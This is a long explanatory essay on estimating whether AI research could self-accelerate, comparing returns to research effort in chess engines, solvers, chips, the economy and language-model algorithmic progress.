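Suppose a company spends 40 per cent of its research budget on staff, 50 per cent on experiments and 10 per cent on running AI researchers. In one year its staff doubles, its experimental compute triples and the computing power for AI researchers grows tenfold. Total effort grows at

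0.4 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 1.06

which is a 2.9-fold rise. If efficiency triples, r is about 1.04. Counting staff alone would have given 1.58.

These weights rest on the assumption that a company minimises its costs, and so moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of extra research. In the example, 1 per cent more staff costs 0.4 per cent of the budget and 1 per cent more experimental compute costs 0.5 per cent. If a dollar is equally productive in both uses, the extra staff must add 0.4 per cent to research effort and the extra compute 0.5 per cent. The argument also assumes that doubling every input doubles effort. This is a matter of definition, since λ accounts for any diminishing returns to effort as a whole.

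Companies may not minimise costs in this way. A company that cannot buy as many chips as it wants at the going price will spend too little on them, so its spending share will understate what additional chips would contribute. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the shares remain informative because they reflect what the company believes about the value of each input, which is a weaker claim than that the shares are the correct weights. The weights are valid only for small changes, so a researcher should update them as the mix of inputs shifts.

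Another option is to adjust total spending for changes in input prices. If spending triples while prices fall by 20 per cent, effort has risen 3.75-fold. Cunningham and colleagues know of no ready-made price index for AI research, where computing gets rapidly cheaper and wages do not. Building one requires the same spending shares as weights, so this approach has the same main data gap. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for the share that companies spend on running AI for research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such information, partly because better estimates of r depend on it.

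### Reverse causation, lags and outside help

Research effort may respond to progress as well as cause it. If more developers join a project when improvements are easy to find, a fitted model will attribute to them progress that would have happened anyway, and the estimate of λ will be too high. If managers add staff when progress stalls, the estimate will be too low. Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, something that changes effort but affects progress only through effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for Stockfish but found no convincing one.

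This problem mainly affects full-series fits, which rely on fluctuations in effort. Under balanced growth, the simple ratio is the same whatever made effort grow, as long as θ stays constant. If research takes a year to improve efficiency, that lag also leaves the ratio of two constant growth rates unchanged. But if effort has just surged, comparing this year's efficiency growth with this year's effort growth underestimates r.

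Outside contributions can distort even the simple ratio. A team may benefit from discoveries in neighbouring fields or from better equipment, neither of which is reflected in its headcount. Erdil and colleagues quote a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they could not construct a research series that covered everything relevant.

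The choice of boundary matters most in young fields. Imagine that a chess project grows from 10 developers to 100 while another 1,000 people elsewhere work on game-playing programs, and that the project's efficiency rises tenfold. Counting only the developers gives an r of 1. If everyone is counted equally, effort grew by only 9 per cent and r is 27. The correct value depends on how much the outsiders' work helped, which is rarely known.

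Omitting computing power is a particular problem for AI estimates. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. If so, an estimate based only on the number of researchers attributes to them gains that also required better hardware. This makes r too high when computing power has grown faster than the workforce.

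### Do rising research costs refute self-improvement?

Some critics argue from research spending without estimating r. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that if AI were improving itself, each improvement should take less human and computational effort than the last. Instead, annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi concludes that these trends refute the core mechanism of an intelligence explosion.

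The MMLU figures are weak evidence of diminishing returns. Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, however fast the underlying technology improves.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, argues that progress can accelerate even while comparable advances require more and more work, provided that the resources for that work grow fast enough. Under Jones's equation, in a closed loop with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 41 per cent more research, net of duplicated work, than the last. But the AI workforce has also doubled, and it does 52 per cent more of this research per month. The next doubling therefore takes 7 per cent less time, even though it uses 87 per cent more researcher-years.

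r is above 1 if the number of researcher-years needed for each doubling of efficiency less than doubles from one doubling to the next, and below 1 if it more than doubles. The same threshold applies to human research under balanced growth, where this requirement rises by a factor of 2^(1/r) with each doubling. The factor is 1.8 when r is 1.2 and 2.4 when r is 0.8, so the requirement rises in both cases. El Louadi's spending figures grow by about 37 per cent a year. If they were a fair measure of research effort, r would be above 1 if efficiency had grown faster than that and below 1 if it had grown more slowly.

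The argument is stronger if it counts chips instead of researchers. In a closed loop with r above 1, a fixed stock of chips completes each doubling faster than the last, so the chip-hours per doubling fall. A rise in chip-hours per doubling would therefore be evidence against a claim that AI was already improving itself at an accelerating rate between 2020 and 2025. It would not show what would happen after automation, because people were still doing most of the research in those years.

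Sunehag defines recursive self-improvement much as El Louadi does. Each system must help build a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Progress could still accelerate even if a system failed this test. Sunehag also recommends counting human and machine work separately, since an AI system that writes code and runs experiments may reduce the human hours per improvement while increasing the computation. If human hours were the bottleneck, the next improvement would then come sooner even though it required more computation.

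## What do chess engines, solvers and computer chips show?

The chess engine Stockfish offers the most detailed software record for estimating the returns to research, because the project publishes data on both its progress and the work behind it. Developers play new versions of the engine against older ones and report the gain in Elo points, the rating scale of competitive chess. Jones's equation needs an efficiency rather than a rating, so Erdil and colleagues converted points into computation. They relied on the project's own figures for how much stronger the engine plays on a faster computer:

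efficiency gain = exp(rating gain / 143)

Under this rule, a version 99 points stronger plays as well as its predecessor would on a computer twice as fast. A gain of 198 points is equivalent to a fourfold speed-up.

The test counts used to measure effort come from Fishtest, a distributed system where developers test patches (proposed changes to the program). Together the records provide a daily effort series and 255 efficiency measurements, starting in 2013.

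### How close is Stockfish to the threshold?

The fitted r, 0.825 before rounding, has a standard error of 0.15. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

0.825 ± 1.96 × 0.15 = 0.53 to 1.12

The threshold of 1 lies inside this interval, about 1.2 standard errors above the estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve and there is no other information, the true value has about a one in eight chance of exceeding 1. Epoch AI therefore treats the result as only weak evidence against an explosion.

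Even the central estimate (λ = 0.39, β = 0.48) implies a very gradual slowdown. A closed loop that started at Stockfish's historical pace would take more than twenty years to slow to half that pace, and by then efficiency would have risen several thousandfold.

The interval allows for random variation in progress but not for errors in the two measures, and fairly small errors could move r across the threshold. If a doubling of computer speed added 80 rating points instead of 99, the same rating history would contain 24 per cent more doublings of efficiency, and r would be about 1.02. Erdil and colleagues used a single conversion for the whole series, although they point out that software gains in general can vary with the scale of the task.

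The count of tests has merits as a measure of effort. It is available for every day, and a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that it had no influence on progress (p = 0.004). But the model's success in predicting the last fifth of the data relies on the 2020 jump, which Erdil and colleagues deliberately placed in the part used for fitting. They did so because the comparison would otherwise have depended on which model happened to leave more room for sudden jumps.

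Counting tests gives a slightly altered parameter the same weight as a new design. It also leaves out the hours developers spend thinking and any work done elsewhere, including the decades of research on neural networks before one produced the 2020 jump.

Suppose extra computers let developers test more marginal patches without thinking any harder, so that true effort rises by only 0.8 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the number of tests. Then r is 0.825/0.8, or 1.03. If patches also need more thought as the program grows more complicated, and true effort rises by 1.3 per cent, r is 0.63. Test counts are closer to a measure of experimental compute than of headcount, so the Stockfish estimate mainly describes the return to running more trials, including any ideas that came with them.

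### Two kinds of solver

A satisfiability solver looks for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. A linear programming solver finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops from several warehouses. Progress in either means finding the answer with less computation, so both series measure how efficiently a program runs, which is the kind of efficiency the closed loop requires.

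The figure for satisfiability comes from *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared old solvers on new computers with new solvers on old computers. They concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in solving. Erdil and colleagues combined this conclusion with the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance and inferred that the efficiency of solvers had also doubled every two years from 1997 to 2018. The figure is rough, and they note that progress has been much faster on some formulas and much slower on others.

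The linear programming estimate comes from *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch et al., 2022), which compares solvers from the start and end of that period. The software became about nine times as efficient over twenty years, or one doubling every 6.3 years.

With author counts as the measure of effort, the results were:

| | Satisfiability | Linear programming |
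|---|---|---|
| Efficiency doubles every | 2 years | 6.3 years |
| Growth in authors implied by the simple ratio | about 9% a year | about 8% a year |
| Simple ratio of growth rates | 4.17 | 1.51 |
| Median estimate of r | 3.54 | 1.08 |
| 90% interval for r | 1.28 to 6.90 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The number of authors grew at nearly the same pace in both fields, so almost all the difference in r comes from the efficiency figures. For satisfiability, the simple ratio would fall to 1 only if the doubling time were more than eight years instead of two. For linear programming, it would fall to 1 if the gain were a little over fourfold instead of ninefold.

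The underlying paper's interval for satisfiability lies entirely above 1, which doesn't match Epoch AI's statement that none of its medians above 1 was statistically significant. But the interval understates the uncertainty, because each estimate rests on one average growth rate, which can hide a slowdown like the one that cut the Stockfish estimate from 2.4 to 0.83. A correction of the same proportion would reduce the simple ratio to about 1.4 for satisfiability and 0.5 for linear programming.

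Author counts are also a poor guide to who improves solvers. A mathematician with one theoretical paper counts as much as someone who spends the year tuning code, and a software company programmer who never publishes is not counted at all. Erdil and colleagues concede that their results are sensitive to the choice of measure and that they had too little data to compare alternatives.

### Surveys of many algorithms

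Researchers have measured algorithmic progress in many more fields than they have measured effort. An early survey was a direct response to Yudkowsky's call for evidence. His institute, MIRI, explained in *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* that it had collected the data to shed light on the economics of an intelligence explosion. The survey covered satisfiability, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, mixed integer programming (a harder relative of linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers) and some forms of machine learning.

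In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from better hardware. The data were often noisy, but most improvements were small and added up to fairly smooth progress from year to year.

Six domains are a small sample. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses a much larger one, assembled from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It groups algorithms into 113 families by the problem they solve, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. It counts an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem.

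On this definition, the gain depends on the size of the problem, so a single number for "algorithmic progress" applies only to a particular problem size. Replacing a method that takes n steps with one that takes log₂ n steps saves a factor of four when n is 16 and about 50,000 when n is a million. In one family, the search for the data point nearest to a given one, Sherry and Thompson found a 15-fold gain for 100 points and a gain of about 4 million for 100 million points.

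They compared each family with the performance of computer processors on a standard set of tests:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Progress varied widely around the median. Just under half the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, mostly because someone found a way to avoid a calculation whose length grew exponentially with the size of the problem. For example, the obvious method of constructing optimal binary search trees, which arrange data for quick lookup, takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to a multiple of n³, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to a multiple of n log n, where it has stayed.

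Grace found smooth curves and Sherry and Thompson found rare, large steps, but they measured different things. Sherry and Thompson don't count changes that only make a program run a few per cent faster, so the algorithm families in their survey averaged only 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm. Grace tracked the performance of working programs, where many such small changes add up. Stockfish improved in both ways, through years of small patches and one jump.

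Theoretical gains may also fail to reach working programs. The fastest known methods for multiplying matrices need so many extra steps at ordinary sizes that nobody uses them. To check how common this is, Sherry and Thompson counted the actual steps for 65 per cent of their algorithm families and found almost no difference from the theoretical gains.

Neither survey includes a series for research effort, so neither can be used to estimate r. Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved 34 per cent of the then-known algorithm families in the 1970s and that the share fell in later decades. Ideas may have become harder to find, which would mean a high β. But some algorithms may already have been the best possible, and researchers may have turned to approximate methods, which the survey leaves out. Telling these explanations apart would require the missing data on who was working on what.

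Such surveys can still test claims about the pattern of progress. They contradict both the view that software gains are negligible beside hardware gains and the view that algorithms improve at some typical rate. They are also relevant to ceilings on progress, because where mathematicians have proved that no faster method exists, further research on that measure has zero return, however many researchers there are.

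### The research cost of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Economists do have a long series on research effort for chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided the total by the earnings of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

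The number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed at about 35 per cent a year in logarithmic terms. Each researcher therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues call this a fall in research productivity, and the 18-fold figure is also the main example in the version they published in 2020.

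Chips have the highest implied return of any field in this section, despite the fall in research productivity. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times and research effort only 4.2 times, so r is about 5. Bloom and colleagues express the same result as a β of 0.2, assuming λ = 1. Research productivity fell so quickly because effort grew so quickly, and they suggest that effort grew because chips are useful almost everywhere, which kept demand strong enough to fund increasingly expensive doublings.

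The estimate stays above 1 under every definition of effort that they tried, although the definitions differ greatly:

| Research spending counted | Growth in effort, 1971–2014 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Only the share related to semiconductors, judged by each firm's patents | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| Broad definition, with conglomerates given less weight | 26-fold | 4.6 |
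| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 2.5 |

The last row overstates the field's growth because it follows two companies from when they were small. In 1971 Intel accounted for 0.4 per cent of the research spending in the baseline series.

A more serious problem is that the chip industry had help from outside, such as advances in materials science. Bloom and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine their finding, since outside help would hide a decline in research productivity rather than create one. But it does make the estimate of r too high, and some of the help may have come from better computers, which engineers use to design chips. Yudkowsky used the same record to ask what would follow if the researchers themselves ran on the chips.

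### Which curve do these data refute?

Bloom and colleagues tested a common assumption in growth economics, that a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. In Jones's equation this is the case β = 0, in which ideas never get harder to find. Research effort on chips had risen 18-fold by 2014, but transistor counts were still doubling every two years. If the assumption had held, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, and counts would have been doubling every six weeks.

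This rules out the most explosive candidate curve, in which β is zero and r is therefore infinite. It doesn't count against a closed loop with r above 1, because ideas get harder to find there too. The chip record counts just as strongly against the opposite extreme, the logarithmic curve from the discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, under which an 18-fold rise in annual effort could not have produced a more than millionfold rise in transistors.

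Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the reported fall in research productivity depends on what counts as an idea. The same data imply an 18-fold fall if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but a rise of about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

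This is a good objection to the title, but it doesn't affect r, which compares growth in transistor counts with growth in effort and doesn't involve counting ideas. However, r does depend on using transistor counts to measure output. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its transistor count, it would have doubled half as often, and r would be 2.6 instead of 5.2.

### A much lower figure for the whole economy

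For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured output by total factor productivity. Its growth rate has fallen by a little less than half since the 1930s, although research effort has risen 23-fold. In the published version, β is about 3.1, again with λ = 1, so r is about 0.32. That is close to the 0.25 from Erdil and colleagues' refit and the 0.27 from dividing the growth rates, 1.41 per cent by 5.15 per cent. According to the blog Nintil, a later study by Böeing and Hünermund applied the same approach outside the United States.

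These three figures agree because they use much the same data, which may not isolate the effect of research. Productivity also depends on regulation, competition and how quickly firms adopt others' inventions. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore studied separately how research turns into patents and how patents turn into growth. Using Census Bureau records of all US firms with employees, they found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A 1 per cent rise in a firm's research spending went with a 0.26 per cent rise in its patents early in the period and a 0.48 per cent rise later. The link between patents and growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but other influences on growth did.

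Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and their estimates do not establish causation. But another study using Census data, described in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), reached a similar conclusion. It found that the returns to research in US manufacturing rose sharply from 1976 to 2018, and it attributes the weak growth that followed to faster obsolescence. On that account, a firm's own research works well, but rivals soon overtake the results. An r of 0.3 for the economy would then partly reflect how long innovations last and how far they spread, neither of which has much bearing on how hard it is to find the next improvement to a program.

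Fort and colleagues add a criticism that applies to every estimate in this section. Jones's equation can match any pair of growth rates exactly if each field and period has its own β, so a good match is not evidence that rising difficulty is why effort has outpaced output.

The threshold for a whole economy also differs from the one for software. Erdil and colleagues model a simple economy in which output pays for capital and capital does the research. If a 1 per cent rise in capital raises output by α per cent, growth accelerates when r + α is above 1. With r at 0.32, α would have to exceed 0.68. Today α is well below that, but it would rise if machines took over most human work. Growth could therefore be explosive after automation even if r for the economy is low, provided that people keep investing in more machines.

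### Do only the successes leave a record?

The estimates span a very wide range. The table's software figures are from Erdil and colleagues, and its chip and crop figures follow from the growth rates and β values in Bloom and colleagues' working paper.

| Field | Period | Measure of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Research spending | about 5 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 1997–2018 | Authors | 3.5 |
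| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors | 1.1 |
| Stockfish | from 2013 | Tests of patches | 0.83 |
| US economy | from 1930 or 1948 | Research spending | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Corn, soybean and wheat yields | 1969–2009 | Research spending | 0.14 to 0.27 |

The three software estimates fall on both sides of 1, and the estimates for the other fields are well above or well below it. Averaging them would be pointless because the fields are not a random sample. Researchers studied these fields because records existed, and people tend to keep records where progress is steady and easy to measure.

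Some cases of this bias are documented. AI Impacts, which collects evidence about the future of AI, notes in its summary of Grace's survey that mixed integer programming attracted attention because its performance had already improved. Other optimisation problems improved less consistently. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that, in many areas, gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson note that the council's evidence came only from linear solvers. In their own survey, most algorithm families had improved more slowly than hardware at every problem size up to a billion.

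Guzey and colleagues make the same complaint about transistors, which became the obvious thing to count only after they had succeeded. An economist studying progress in computing a century or two earlier would have had to count mechanical gears or electrical relays, and there is no evidence that either count ever grew exponentially.

Choosing fields for their rapid progress raises estimates of r if effort is unaffected. But successful fields also attract money and people, as the chip industry did, and faster growth in effort lowers r. The net effect on r is therefore uncertain. It may also be modest for AI, which has also progressed quickly, so the half of textbook algorithms that stagnated is not the natural comparison.

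The bias is a bigger problem for evidence about ceilings. To learn how r falls as a field approaches its limit, researchers would need detailed records of effort and efficiency from fields where progress stopped. Those records are the least likely to exist, because people have little reason to keep measuring or funding work on a program that has stopped improving.

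## How fast has AI software improved, and what does that number measure?

Researchers can measure progress in chess software directly by playing an old version of the Stockfish engine against a new one on the same computer. Language models are harder to compare, because testing an old training method at today's scale would mean paying for an enormous training run with no other use. Researchers therefore usually estimate algorithmic progress in AI indirectly, from existing models.

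### Progress as a residual

Training compute, the computation used in a model's final training run, has grown very quickly, so a better model is not proof of better algorithms. Researchers usually work out how much improvement the extra compute would have produced by itself and attribute the rest to algorithms.

Suppose that, with any fixed method, ten times as much training compute adds 10 points to a test score. A model from 2023 scores 50, and a model from 2025 with ten times the compute scores 75. Scale explains 10 of the 25 extra points. To gain the other 15 with the old method, the developers would have needed about 32 times as much compute again (10 to the power 1.5). Efficiency therefore rose 32-fold in two years, or 5.6-fold a year. In natural logarithms, the calculation is:

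g_A = (yearly gain in score) / k − g_T

Here g_T is the growth rate of training compute, and k is the number of points gained per unit increase in the logarithm of training compute. In the example, k is 4.34, so g_A is 12.5/4.34 − 1.15 = 1.73, which is again 5.6-fold a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, or the amount of compute the old method would have needed for the same result.

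Cunningham and colleagues compare the measured rate of AI software improvement with total factor productivity, the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. Both are residuals, so they include the effects of anything the calculation leaves out. The AI figure therefore includes the effects of better training data, training aimed at the test itself and any errors in the compute figures.

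### The threefold estimate

The best-known figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss, or how badly it predicts text, from its size and the amount of text it learns from:

loss = L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the quantity of training text. L₀ is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and a, b, p and q are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a newer model performs as if it were larger and trained on more text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so with N and D fixed, the growth rates of the two effective quantities add up to the growth rate of efficiency.

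They fitted this equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using scores on standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year, which people usually round to three. The 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. In February 2026, Anson Ho reported for Epoch AI that a later recalculation with updated data widened this range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

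One of two important assumptions here is that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. If the laboratories with the most chips also have the best algorithms, the fit attributes some of the software's contribution to the chips. Ho concedes that this assumption is false and that correcting it could change the estimate substantially in either direction.

The other assumption is that progress saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their model, including three with different or changing scaling exponents, which let the savings depend on scale. Those three predicted the data almost as well as the version they chose, so the historical record was not enough to determine whether the savings depend on scale.

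### Why the estimates differ

Later researchers changed the measure of performance, the stages of training they counted, or both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a capability index, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments instead of relying only on published models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) made another statistical estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues report how much cheaper it has become to match GPT-2.

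| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All training, but mostly pretraining in practice | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Benchmark performance | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho, February 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | Pretraining | 1.5-fold | |
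| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier runs | Pretraining | 2.5-fold | |
| Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | Pretraining | 2.5-fold | |

The last row is the 700-fold gain over seven years described earlier, expressed as a yearly rate. The figures in the two rows for Gundlach and colleagues come from Cunningham and colleagues' summary. The current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives a gain of about 2.1-fold a year for training runs that grew in line with those of notable models in general. For very small runs, it gives a total gain of about 20-fold over roughly a decade, or about 1.3-fold a year.

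The estimates differ partly because they count different things. A model first learns to predict text in pretraining, then learns to solve problems and follow instructions in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A measure based on pretraining loss would therefore show almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3.

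Ho's tenfold figure is meant to include post-training. It is a personal judgement, not a fitted estimate, and its range is an 80 per cent interval. Companies have published too little about their post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on k, the gain in the index from extra compute. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, but they had only three such families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The average k was 0.168. At fixed compute, frontier scores rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year. The estimate is fourfold using only the LLaMA 2 models and twentyfold using only LLaMA 3.1. When k is smaller, extra compute raises the index less, so the same rise in scores implies a larger gain in software efficiency.

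A simpler method picks a performance level and tracks how the minimum compute needed to reach it changes over time. This avoids choosing an equation, but often relies on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this is a fivefold gain in a month, which compounds to 244 million-fold in a year.

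Even identical rates can describe different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares three estimates of around three- or fourfold improvement a year, two for the cost of training a model and one for the cost of running it. The simple closed loop depends on the running cost, which none of the estimates in the table measures.

### Gains that grow with scale

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct that gain from its parts. If the estimate is right, removing the important inventions of that period from a modern model should make it much less efficient.

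Researchers removed or replaced one component of small models at a time, such as the method of encoding word order or the procedure for adjusting parameters, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but together they gave only a 7.9-fold gain over an older design. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, still left the total below 100-fold.

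Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of many sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, the type of network it replaced after 2017. For each, they fitted the part of the loss that training can remove to a power of compute:

removable loss = constant × (training compute)^(−s)

The exponent s was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's efficiency advantage. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. A Transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's, so those improvements save about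 the same proportion of compute at every scale.

This is scale-dependent progress, in which an improvement saves more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues found a second example in the move from the "Kaplan" rule to the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which matters most in large runs. The Chinchilla rule calls for spending more of a growing compute budget on training text and less on model size than the Kaplan rule does.

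Gundlach and colleagues extended the reconstruction to about 1.3 × 10²² operations. That is the 2023 point on a trend through notable AI models in general, which rises less steeply than the trend for the best models alone. The total gain is:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the gain. The remaining gap to 22,000 is about 6.5-fold, and better data or many small inventions might explain it.

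The experiments show that the Transformer's advantage grows over the range tested, but the total depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 point. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, or from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap, since few people have studied how to train them at scale.

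Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. If a company trained ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers and invented nothing new, its efficiency relative to LSTMs would still rise by about 63 per cent a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Its efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers would stay at twofold. A residual calculated from an old baseline can therefore keep rising after discoveries have stopped.

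A new method can still be valuable to a company with a large but fixed stock of chips. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers in runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations would bring the whole 352-fold gain at once, but further gains would then need either another invention or more compute.

### What if training compute stopped growing?

The usual residual assumes C = A·T, where C is capability measured as effective compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If A doubles, C doubles, whatever the size of T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

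C = min(A, T) · T

In this version, better algorithms help only while A is below T. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability (C) | Measured efficiency (C/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 40,000 | 200 |

Better algorithms double capability from the first row to the second, as in the standard model. They improve tenfold from the second row to the third, but capability stays the same because the training runs are too small to use them. Compute doubles in the last row, and measured efficiency doubles too, although nobody has discovered a better algorithm.

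While A and T grow together, C/T rises steadily, and a researcher cannot tell from it whether A or T is causing the rise. The difference appears only when compute stops growing. A closed loop on a fixed stock of chips might produce many better algorithms, but capability could never exceed T², or 10,000 when T is 100.

Recent models give some reason to doubt the extreme version. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), an article in the AI publication Transformer. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Under min(A, T)·T, capability could not rise like this once algorithms were ahead of compute. It could before that point, so these cases do not rule out a later limit.

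Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply to the pessimistic reading, based on what economists call directed technical change. Growing compute may have led researchers to methods that work best at large scale. A company that expects to have ten times as many chips has little reason to perfect small training runs, and a company without those chips cannot test large-scale methods. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might turn to methods that get more from a fixed amount of compute, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

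On this view, progress in small runs has been slow partly because researchers directed their effort elsewhere. The GPT-2 figure fits this view, since efficiency at a level far below today's frontier still rose about 2.5-fold a year. But the figure is only suggestive, because nobody has observed a leading laboratory working for years with fixed compute. Anson Ho also suspects that inventions with very large gains at fixed scale are hard to find, because otherwise people would probably have found them already.

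### Algorithms or data?

Alternatively, much of the residual may have little to do with algorithms at any scale. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that companies mainly improved their training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference to training data that is more plentiful and closer to what benchmarks test, including synthetic mathematics problems and code written by other models. He presents this as a judgement from experience and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data.

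In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The newest data alone gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newest recipe alone a 3.7-fold gain, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the separate gains on a logarithmic scale. Using both together raised efficiency about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold total that multiplying the separate gains would give.

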